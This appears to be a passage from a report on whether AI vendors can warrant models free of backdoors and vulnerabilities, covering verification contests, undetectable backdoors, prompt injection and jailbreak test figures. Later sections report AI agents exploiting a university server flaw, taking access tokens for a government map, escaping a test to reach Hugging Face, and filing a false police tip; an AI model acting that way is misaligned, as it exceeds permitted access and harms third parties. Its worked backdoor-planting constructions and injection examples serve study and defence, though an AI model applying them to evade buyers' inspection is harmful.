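*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest in which verification tools attempt the same problems on similar hardware. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 in the previous contest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the 2026 benchmarks. A problem counts as solved if the tool either proved the requirement or found a counterexample.

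| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets set rules across ranges of sensor readings | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's rewordings gets the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label | 123 of 200 |
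| Medium image classifier | 3.6 million | Same | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same, for changes to one pixel or more | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first verified the aircraft networks, some problems took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but each proof about it covers only slightly altered versions of one picture. The dedicated benchmark for transformers, the design behind today's language models, uses versions with only two or three layers, shrunk to make verification feasible. These models classify only about 60% of images correctly, and DeepSeek's R1 has nearly nine million times as many parameters as the larger of them.

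The sentence classifiers come closest to the retailer's problem. They tell apart two kinds of messages, such as medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the network that the tools check reads only those numbers, so the tools proved nothing about the language model itself. The tools also found the requirement to be false in 662 of the 1,080 cases.

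Verification tools make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once. The tenth-placed tool reported proving all 200 requirements on the vision transformers, far more than the winner, but it had given wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

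Some tools offer a statistical guarantee for larger networks instead. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has one such method, which scales better but gives only a probability. Like the million clean tests, a guarantee based on samples provides little evidence about how a model will behave on an input that an attacker chose in advance.

### Why there is no statement to prove

A requirement for the aircraft networks can be written in one sentence, such as "for all sensor readings within these ranges, the network must not give this advice". Nobody has written a comparable sentence defining what it means for a model to contain no malicious behaviour.

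A good model cannot meet a version of the image requirement under which adding any ten tokens to an email must not change its decision. If a customer adds "ignore this, my parcel has just arrived", the model should stop processing the refund. Changing a few pixels slightly almost never changes what a picture shows, whereas a few words can reverse the meaning of an email. A precise rule against backdoors would have to separate the phrases that should change the decision from those that should not, and the retailer bought the model in large part to work that out.

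A second attempt might require that the model never approve a refund the retailer's policy forbids. The verifier would then need the policy in mathematical form and the facts of every order, some of which, such as whether the parcel really arrived broken, are in neither the email nor the database. The requirement would also forbid ordinary mistakes, so a proof would have to show that the model never approves a refund by mistake. That is almost certainly false, and it is more than a no-backdoor warranty promises.

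A third warranty would forbid hidden behaviour that depends on a particular input. That would also ban refusals that vendors train in deliberately, such as refusals to help with weapons. The dispute over DeepSeek's R1 also showed that you cannot tell from a model's weights whether anyone meant harm.

Vendors can still state and prove narrower requirements, especially about the ordinary software around a model. A program that blocks any refund above $100 without a manager's approval is easy to specify and check. The limit would hold whatever phrase the fraudster used, but he could still collect repeated refunds of up to $100.

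### The refuted hypothesis and AI-written proofs

Until October 2026, theorists had a stronger reason to think that verification would always be slow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, so adding a fixed number of variables doubles the work. Because a 3-SAT puzzle can be translated into a neural network of similar size, the hypothesis implied that verifying the hardest networks would take time exponential in the number of neurons.

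OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work released on 26 October, with a proof that a computer checked line by line, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The argument that verification must take exponential time therefore no longer has a basis.

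The 2017 result still stands, because it did not depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithms take less than exponential time, but that can still be far too long. For example, a method that needed 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would count as an improvement, but it would take about 2^50,000 steps for a million variables. Translating a network into a 3-SAT puzzle also creates variables for its arithmetic, so a model with billions of weights would produce a puzzle with many billions of variables. P versus NP, the question of whether every NP-complete problem has a truly fast solution, was still open in early December 2026.

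Faster algorithms may eventually help with larger networks, and AI already helps to build verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University spent two months building Vibecheck with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0 and no incorrect results. The university's older tool, nnenum, finished eleventh.

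AI systems that can write long, machine-checked proofs could also prove requirements that people have found too laborious to prove. Somebody still has to state the requirement, and the checker confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. If the statement left out the refund phrase, a valid proof would leave the backdoor in place. The paper that introduced the sentence-classifier benchmark suggests using small verified networks to screen messages before a larger model sees them. With AI's help, a vendor might prove a good deal about such a filter, but the proof would not cover the larger model's weights.

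## Backdoors that are proved to be undetectable

Better scanners may find some of the backdoors that TrojAI's detectors missed. For some models, though, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will find, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for several kinds of classifier, which are models that choose between answers such as "approve" and "refuse".

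In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The model does well on the bank's tests. The company then charges loan applicants to tell them which digits of their application to change so that the model approves it.

### Two kinds of detection

The theorems compare an honest trainer, who runs an agreed training method, with a dishonest one, who runs a different method that produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest trainer's classifiers from the honest trainer's. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

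In black-box detection, the tester can submit inputs and see the answers, like a retailer using a hosted model. In white-box detection, the tester also has the full weights, like someone who downloads an open-weight model. A backdoor that evades white-box detection is much harder to build.

### A signature as the trigger

The first construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, which vendors also use to sign model files. A signer keeps a private key and publishes a public one. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the private key's owner can produce one.

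Suppose the retailer buys a small classifier that approves refund claims of up to $50 and refuses larger ones. Each claim has a code number and ends with a reference number, which an honest classifier would ignore. The dishonest vendor adds a check that cubes the reference number, divides the result by 33 and compares the remainder with the claim's code. If they match, the classifier approves the claim whatever its size. Otherwise it applies the $50 rule.

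A fraudster has a $900 claim with code 2. The vendor uses its private key, 7, to calculate 2^7 = 128, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 29. The fraudster enters 29 as the reference number. The classifier cubes 29 to get 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2. This matches the claim's code, so the classifier approves the claim.

Anyone could break this toy by trying all 33 possible remainders. Real signature schemes use far longer numbers and extra safeguards, so guessing is infeasible. A black-box tester would see only the $50 rule. Even a tester with the whole classifier, including the public key, could not find an input on which it differs from the honest version. But that tester might notice the signature check, so the construction is not white-box undetectable. Seeing other people's fraudulent claims would not help anyone forge a new one, because each signature fits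 a single message.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also depends on them.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable, but it covers a narrow class of networks. They have one hidden layer, and the trainer draws that layer's weights at random and never adjusts them. For an input x, the network's answer is the sign of

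w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Here each g is a list of random weights, and g·x is the sum of each weight times its matching input. Each b is a random shift. Training sets only the w values.

A cosine of this form changes sign whenever its total moves by a whole number of cycles plus a half. The dishonest trainer picks a secret key, k, and draws the "random" weights g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus a half for every neuron. For example, in a network with two inputs and the key (1, 2), neurons with weights (0.7, 0.4), (−0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 1.2) give 1.5, −0.5 and 2.5. Adding the key to an input therefore flips the sign of every cosine, so a sum of, say, −0.8 becomes +0.8 and a refusal becomes an approval.

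An inspector could work out the key with two inputs and exact halves, but with hundreds of inputs and small random errors, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would be at least as hard as some well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently.

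They also give a version for ReLU networks, which relies on the assumed difficulty of a problem called planted clique. Suppose coin flips decide which pairs among a million people are friends, and then someone may secretly pick a group and make all its members friends with each other. The assumption is that no efficient method can tell whether this happened if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is 1,000 here.

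In both versions the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so it could prove to the customer that it had run the agreed program on the agreed data, and the backdoor would still be there. These backdoors are easy to copy, however, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

### Certifying robustness

A classifier is robust if small changes to an input do not change its answer, and verification tools for image networks are meant to prove this property. Even if an honest training method always produced robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could produce ones that look the same but give a wrong answer somewhere close to every input. A sound certification tool never certifies a classifier that is not robust, so it would not certify these. If the tool was also efficient, it could not distinguish them from the honest classifiers,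 so it would fail to certify nearly all of those too.

In the white-box result, this limit applies to tools that read the weights, but only for the networks the result covers. In the signature result, it applies to tools that can only submit inputs. A tool that reads the weights might detect the signature check, but it could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the cosine construction, an attacker without the backdoor key can efficiently outperform one who has it. Such an attack must work about equally well on honest cosine networks, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Honest cosine networks are therefore probably not robust either, and the key gives its owner little that other attackers lack.

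### Deeper networks and language models

Training adjusts the weights throughout a commercial model's many layers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the 2022 white-box proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas trained weights follow no known formula. Their own construction adapts the idea behind the ReLU backdoor to trained image classifiers. Another 2026 construction for modern classifiers hides the backdoor in a network's internal representations and survived several defences, but Bogdanov and colleagues say the evidence for that is experimental.

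Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses its input, whose later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer plants a secret pattern that the first layer almost cancels out, so adding it to any input barely changes the output.

No test can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. The proof leaves a small margin for detection. If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, a test could flag backdoored networks at most about 10 percentage points more often than clean ones, ignoring slowly growing factors. The backdoor makes the network treat two different inputs as alike, which could let a forged document pass as a genuine one, but its owner cannot use it to make the network give any answer they choose. An honest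 vendor could plant such a backdoor to prove later that a stolen model was its own.

For language models the results are weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension that uses obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. Obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and the proof requires the models without backdoors to contain obfuscated programs too, which ordinary models do not. Other researchers have written a cryptographic check directly into a transformer's weights. This can prevent others from finding the trigger, but it does not prove that the check is undetectable.

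So nobody has proved that an ordinary large language model can hide a backdoor from an expert who has its weights. The signature result does apply to hosted models, because the vendor could put the signature check in the software around the model, and the retailer, which sees only replies, could not find it.

### Whether the findings of 2026 break the assumptions

AI systems found many weaknesses in cryptography during 2026, but none of the published ones breaks these assumptions.

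Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer signature scheme. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not publish the methods. A dishonest trainer could avoid a broken scheme, because cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function. The Exponential Time Hypothesis has been refuted, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a simpler proof. The refutation does not rule out one-way functions, because reversing them could still take far too long.

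The lattice assumption faced a more serious challenge in August 2026, when Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, posted a draft claiming an efficient quantum algorithm for general lattice problems. Such an algorithm would have directly refuted the assumption. Nine days later, three researchers published a proof that the algorithm could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Simon revised his draft in October, but the three researchers had not withdrawn their proof.

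On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure and underlie some US government encryption standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and that its other results strengthen the case for them. The cosine backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, so the attack does not affect its assumption. The attack is also impractical, since breaking even the smallest of the standards would take far more than 2^1,000 operations. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four who proved the backdoor theorems, told NPR that it matters only if there are quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more" (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

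Decades of work on the planted clique problem have also produced no efficient algorithm for finding cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices in the graph, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds an encryption scheme that relies on the problem being hard.

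If someone broke one of these assumptions, the proof that relies on it would fail, and inspectors might be able to detect that kind of backdoor. But the deep-network backdoor would stay undetectable even if every lattice problem became easy, because the result uses lattices only to show that outsiders cannot exploit the pattern.

### What follows for a warranty

No efficient inspection can correctly determine whether every model is free of backdoors. If an efficient test passes 99% of clean cosine networks, it must also pass about 99% of the backdoored ones, so the buyer learns nothing from a pass about whether a network has this kind of backdoor. A buyer therefore cannot verify a general promise that a model has no hidden behaviour. Inspection can still catch cruder backdoors, and it may still be possible to show that a particular small network has none.

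A promise that the buyer cannot check may still be worth paying for, since a warranty is meant to spare the buyer the checking. The retailer would need evidence only after something went wrong, and by then an undetectable backdoor may have left some. With the cosine network, comparing one fraudulent input with its original would reveal the key, and an expert could show a court that adding the key flips other answers too. With the signature version, an expert would need the full classifier to show that the fraudulent claims pass a hidden check. If the vendor hosted the model, the retailer would first have to get the classifier from the vendor.

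The theorems assume a malicious trainer who uses a dishonest method and keeps the key, so they do not show that any vendor's model has a backdoor. A company that trains its own model knows whether it set out to plant one, so it could truthfully warrant that it planted none. It could not give the same assurance about the makers of a base model or a rogue employee who controlled the random numbers, but a strict warranty would cover their backdoors too.

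Outsiders are more likely to reach an honest vendor's model through poisoned data, which the cryptographic theorems do not cover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot be cryptographically hidden if the attacker's secret rule enters training only through the labels (the attached answers) on poisoned examples. Training that installs the rule from examples is itself a way to learn it, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails as well.

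Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When the trigger instead depended on a rule that is cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The result does not cover attackers who alter the weights or the random numbers, or who tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

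The 2022 theorems are the wrong basis for refusing to warrant against poisoned data, but a vendor would still have a practical reason to refuse. Kaneko's defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and expects to get them from deliberate attack testing or from studying an incident. A vendor normally has no such examples before a sale. Kaneko's proof also concerns working out a backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

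### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered several ways to neutralise an undetectable backdoor. In one, the customer could supply the random numbers for training and make the trainer prove that it used them. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the approach suits a customer that is only renting computing power. A retailer also buys the vendor's expertise, so it has no agreed training method to check against.

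Further training is also an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, because most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive it. The paper also proves that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers as the original and ordinary training never changes it.

Another method, smoothing, runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. It works if the noise is much larger than the change the key makes. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses bigger changes, and adding enough noise to defeat that backdoor may make the model useless.

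Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a defense that does not depend on the size of the change. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of questions. You want 27 + 58 but suspect that somebody has tampered with the program's answer to that question. You can avoid asking it directly by picking a random number, say 40, and asking for 27 + 40, which is 67, and 58 − 40, which is 18. You then ask for 67 + 18, which is 85. Each round uses three answers, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

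The method works on a model under two main conditions:

- **The model must be accurate on typical inputs.** The defence combines its answers to random, typical questions, so the backdoor must affect only rare ones.
- **The true answers must follow a suitable mathematical pattern.** The team's proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and yes-or-no answers dominated by a few simple patterns, such as short decision trees.

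The defence requires no other assumptions about the model, however maliciously it was trained. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so a customer could use it on a hosted model. But no such method can work for every kind of data, and it is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch.

A refund decision might meet the second condition if it depended only on the price, the order date and whether the customer had claimed before. The retailer could then replace the model with a few lines of ordinary software. For free-text emails, nobody knows of a pattern that would meet the condition, and the method does not clean the replies a model drafts. Its inventors describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on real systems.

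## Known vulnerabilities that vendors cannot fully fix

Even if nobody has tampered with the retailer's model, a promise that it is "free of vulnerabilities" would be false when the vendor signed it, because strangers can steer the model with text. Vendors publish figures for how often such attacks succeed.

### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to most databases. If the retailer's website inserts whatever a visitor types into a command such as "find the orders of the customer named ...", a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can extend the command, and the database may return everyone's orders. Parameterised queries fix this completely. The website sends the database the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the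 database searches for a customer whose name is that text and finds none. This works for any text a visitor could type, and a reviewer can confirm it by reading the code.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. The vendor's rules, the retailer's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Markers can show where the email begins, and vendors train models to give priority to instructions outside it. But the model learned that priority from examples, and unusual text can override it. Training the model to ignore every request in an email would make it useless, because the retailer wants it to act on many of them, such as a request to change a delivery address.

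In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its special powers. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A warranty that a model has no vulnerabilities would amount to the same claim.

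Two weeks later, OpenAI reached much the same view about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one test, a model that OpenAI had trained to attack the agent planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The government agency sells no models, so it does not share a vendor's interest in lowering customers' expectations.

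Later assessments are more optimistic about how often attacks work, but none concludes that the problem is solved. In August 2026, prompt injection still ranked first on the list of risks to language-model applications published by OWASP, a software-security foundation. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that few incidents had been recorded.

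### Success rates in vendors' own tests

Vendors report their test results in system cards, long documents published with new models. VentureBeat gives figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from a June card. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* give the summer's figures for Opus 5. The security firm Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

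| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Writing code | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Writing code | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
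| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing the web, 129 scenarios | Not reported | 3.7%, or 0% with safeguards |

The number of attempts matters because a fraudster can keep emailing the retailer for free. An attack on Opus 4.6 usually failed on a single attempt but succeeded more often than not when the attacker could keep trying. If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Some scenarios are evidently harder to break than others, so a buyer cannot calculate the risk from 1,000 emails by multiplying the risk from one.

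Attack success rates also vary by test. In the browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.7% of the time against Opus 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark the order reversed, with rates of 5.9% for Sonnet 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the coding test in February, but the later Opus 4.8 did not in June, either because the test had become harder or because the newer model was weaker at it. A warranty that quoted one success rate would also have to name the test.

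Anthropic published the Gray Swan comparison, which shows its own models ahead of a competitor's. OpenAI's figures for a newer model are better, but they come from a different test. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model himself, and scored 97.13% on indirect attacks, which arrive in material the model reads. If that score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in 35 indirect attacks, the kind the retailer's fraudster uses, gets through.

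### Jailbreaks and independent tests

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to talk a model into breaking its rules. For example, a shopper might coax a retailer's model into writing abuse and post the result online. Cisco tested 15 models from five American vendors with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in which the attacker responded to each refusal, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

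Attacks spread over a conversation usually succeeded far more often than single prompts. The success rates were 24.7% and 2.7% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 16.2% and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, and 73.3% and 18.1% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Single prompts worked better against Amazon's models, so a vendor that published only one of the two figures could mislead buyers in either direction. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that turning on xAI's reasoning mode roughly halved the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast, from 88%. A customer could therefore make the product much less safe by changing one setting. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Newer models have also replaced most of those it tested.

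AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found a similar split. Ready-made jailbreaks, such as requests written in code or framed as role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the successful attacks came from a second AI model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and they usually took one or two rewrites. A model could pass a very large test of known attacks and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

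### Patching a program and retraining a model

Vendors can patch the software around a model as they would any other software. In March 2026, according to TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*, researchers at the security firm Oasis combined three flaws in Anthropic's website to steal a user's past conversations. One flaw let a link carry hidden text into a new chat, and another let links on an Anthropic address send visitors to any site. Anthropic quickly fixed the hidden-text flaw and was working on the other two. An engineer can check such a fix by trying the same link again and reading the few lines of code that changed. But the model may still obey hidden text that arrives by another route.

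Changing how a model responds usually means more training, and the effect is hard to predict. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, then retrained the model separately to resist the attacks each tool found. One tool succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and the other on 33.39%, but retraining against the more successful tool produced the weaker defence. The strongest of three attacks that neither retrained model had seen hijacked that model 47.5% of the time and the other 27.5%.

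The test used only 40 tasks, all chosen because simple attacks had already beaten the original model. The percentages stand for 19 and 11 of those tasks (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). Chance could produce a gap of eight tasks, but the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the team's four comparisons. Zorz and colleagues think the better tool kept rewording a few tricks, so retraining fixed a few vulnerabilities and left others. The retailer would therefore learn little from a vendor's statement that it had trained a model on thousands of successful attacks.

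Retraining can also damage the product. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but when it meets an injected instruction, it has to ignore it and still finish the job. He et al. warn that standard training can teach an agent to give up whenever a document looks suspicious. Their method rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check each step against the user's request. Ready-made attacks then almost never worked, and the retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. But attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

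OpenAI has used a similar approach on a commercial model. *PISmith* (2026), the paper that introduced one of the two attack tools, describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other, and used the attacker in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported several times fewer failures than the previous model on its hardest test of direct attacks, with no measurable loss of ability. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the 20.0% failure rate in Anthropic's comparison, which used indirect attacks. Improvement against one kind of attack doesn't guarantee the same improvement against another, and vendors have no complete list of the kinds of attack.

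### What vulnerability catalogues record

Buyers often rely on the security industry's public catalogues of vulnerabilities to decide what counts as "known". The best known, CVE, gives each flaw in a product its own number. Prompt injection flaws can receive one. Cross mentions CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, that let an attacker extract data without the victim doing anything. But that entry covers one product, while language models in general tend to follow a stranger's instructions. This tendency doesn't clearly fit in a list of separate flaws, because it varies from one test to the next and no version removes it.

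Other lists describe types of weakness. OWASP's list ranks kinds of risk but doesn't name the models that have them. CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses, includes the confused deputy, which David C thinks is the closest match for prompt injection. The retailer can't use either list to find out whether a particular model has a weakness serious enough to matter.

A promise of "no known vulnerabilities" could mean two things. If a "known" flaw is one with a CVE number, a vendor could truthfully make this promise about a model that fails a fifth of the time in tests. If it is any flaw the vendor knows about, the vendor's own system card would prove the promise false. European law uses similar wording in a duty it places on makers of some digital products, so the ambiguity also matters outside contracts.

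### Harm from a model that nobody attacked

A model can also cause harm with no attacker involved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described Claude models acting on real websites in ways nobody had asked for. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the university's server, and used the flaw to run commands there and finish its calculations. Another model was supposed to work out where a photo was taken. When it could not click through a government property map, it took access tokens and queried the map's server directly, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

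A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen somebody "matching the description". Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Anthropic thought the model was making up example text and was not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it on 28 September, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

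Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, and others in 2026 were worse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July after escaping from an isolated test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. The company blames the models' tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

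The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Claude models ran in these exercises without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products, so the results are weak evidence of how often a customer would see such behaviour. The October cases are closer to a customer's experience, because several began with ordinary work such as a statistics task.

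Suppose the retailer lets its model trace late parcels. The model hits an error on a courier's website and breaks into the courier's server to finish the job, and the courier sues the retailer. The retailer's malicious-code warranty uses the Salesforce definition, which lists "agents" as a type of malicious code. In 2019 the word would have meant small background programs, but the retailer could argue that it also covers AI agents. It would then have to show that the agent was "intended to do harm", when the vendor intended it to trace parcels. Nor could the retailer rely on the commands that broke into the server, because the model wrote them months after the vendor delivered the product, which never contained them.

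The sample clause in Contreras would suit the retailer better because it does not depend on intent. But almost any model that can write and run commands may cause damage, so a vendor that accepted the clause for an agent would risk breaching it from the first day.

A knowledge qualifier would protect the vendor at the retailer's expense. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three of the four break-ins. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. If Anthropic had warranted in March that it knew of no such break-in by its models, the warranty would have been true.

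### Whether the remaining risk is small enough to warrant

Sellers of ordinary software give malicious-code warranties without being certain they are true. One view is that filters and restricted permissions have made successful attacks rare enough for model vendors to accept the same kind of risk.

The best evidence is the browsing test of Opus 5. Anthropic's Auto Mode, which produced the 0% result, has one filter that looks for hidden instructions in whatever the model is about to read and another that blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to beat both. Serious accidents also look rare in most settings. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

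Neither figure is as reassuring as it looks. By the same arithmetic as for the million clean emails, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of future attacks. The accident rate depends on the task, as the nine cases in 43 British test runs show. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although the company has a commercial interest because it sells protection. Even a small success rate can mean many successful attacks for a vendor with many customers. If those customers together received a million hostile emails a year and 0.2% worked, the vendor would face about 2,000 successful attacks.

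Restricted permissions are a stronger basis for a warranty than filters, because ordinary code can enforce them. David C recommends giving a model that is reading a stranger's text only the permissions the stranger would have. The retailer's model could then look up the order mentioned in an email and draft a reply, but it could not open other customers' records or send anything without a member of staff. The fraudster who asked for the previous customer's address would not get it, because the model could not access it. He might still get the model to write a bad draft, which a member of staff would have to review.

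A vendor could warrant limits like these without knowing whether anyone will ever solve prompt injection. But the limits make the model less useful, since the retailer wanted to save its staff from reading every email. If the vendor sells only access to a model, the retailer or the company that built the email product decides which records the model can open. A model vendor that warranted the outcome would then be taking responsibility for their choices.

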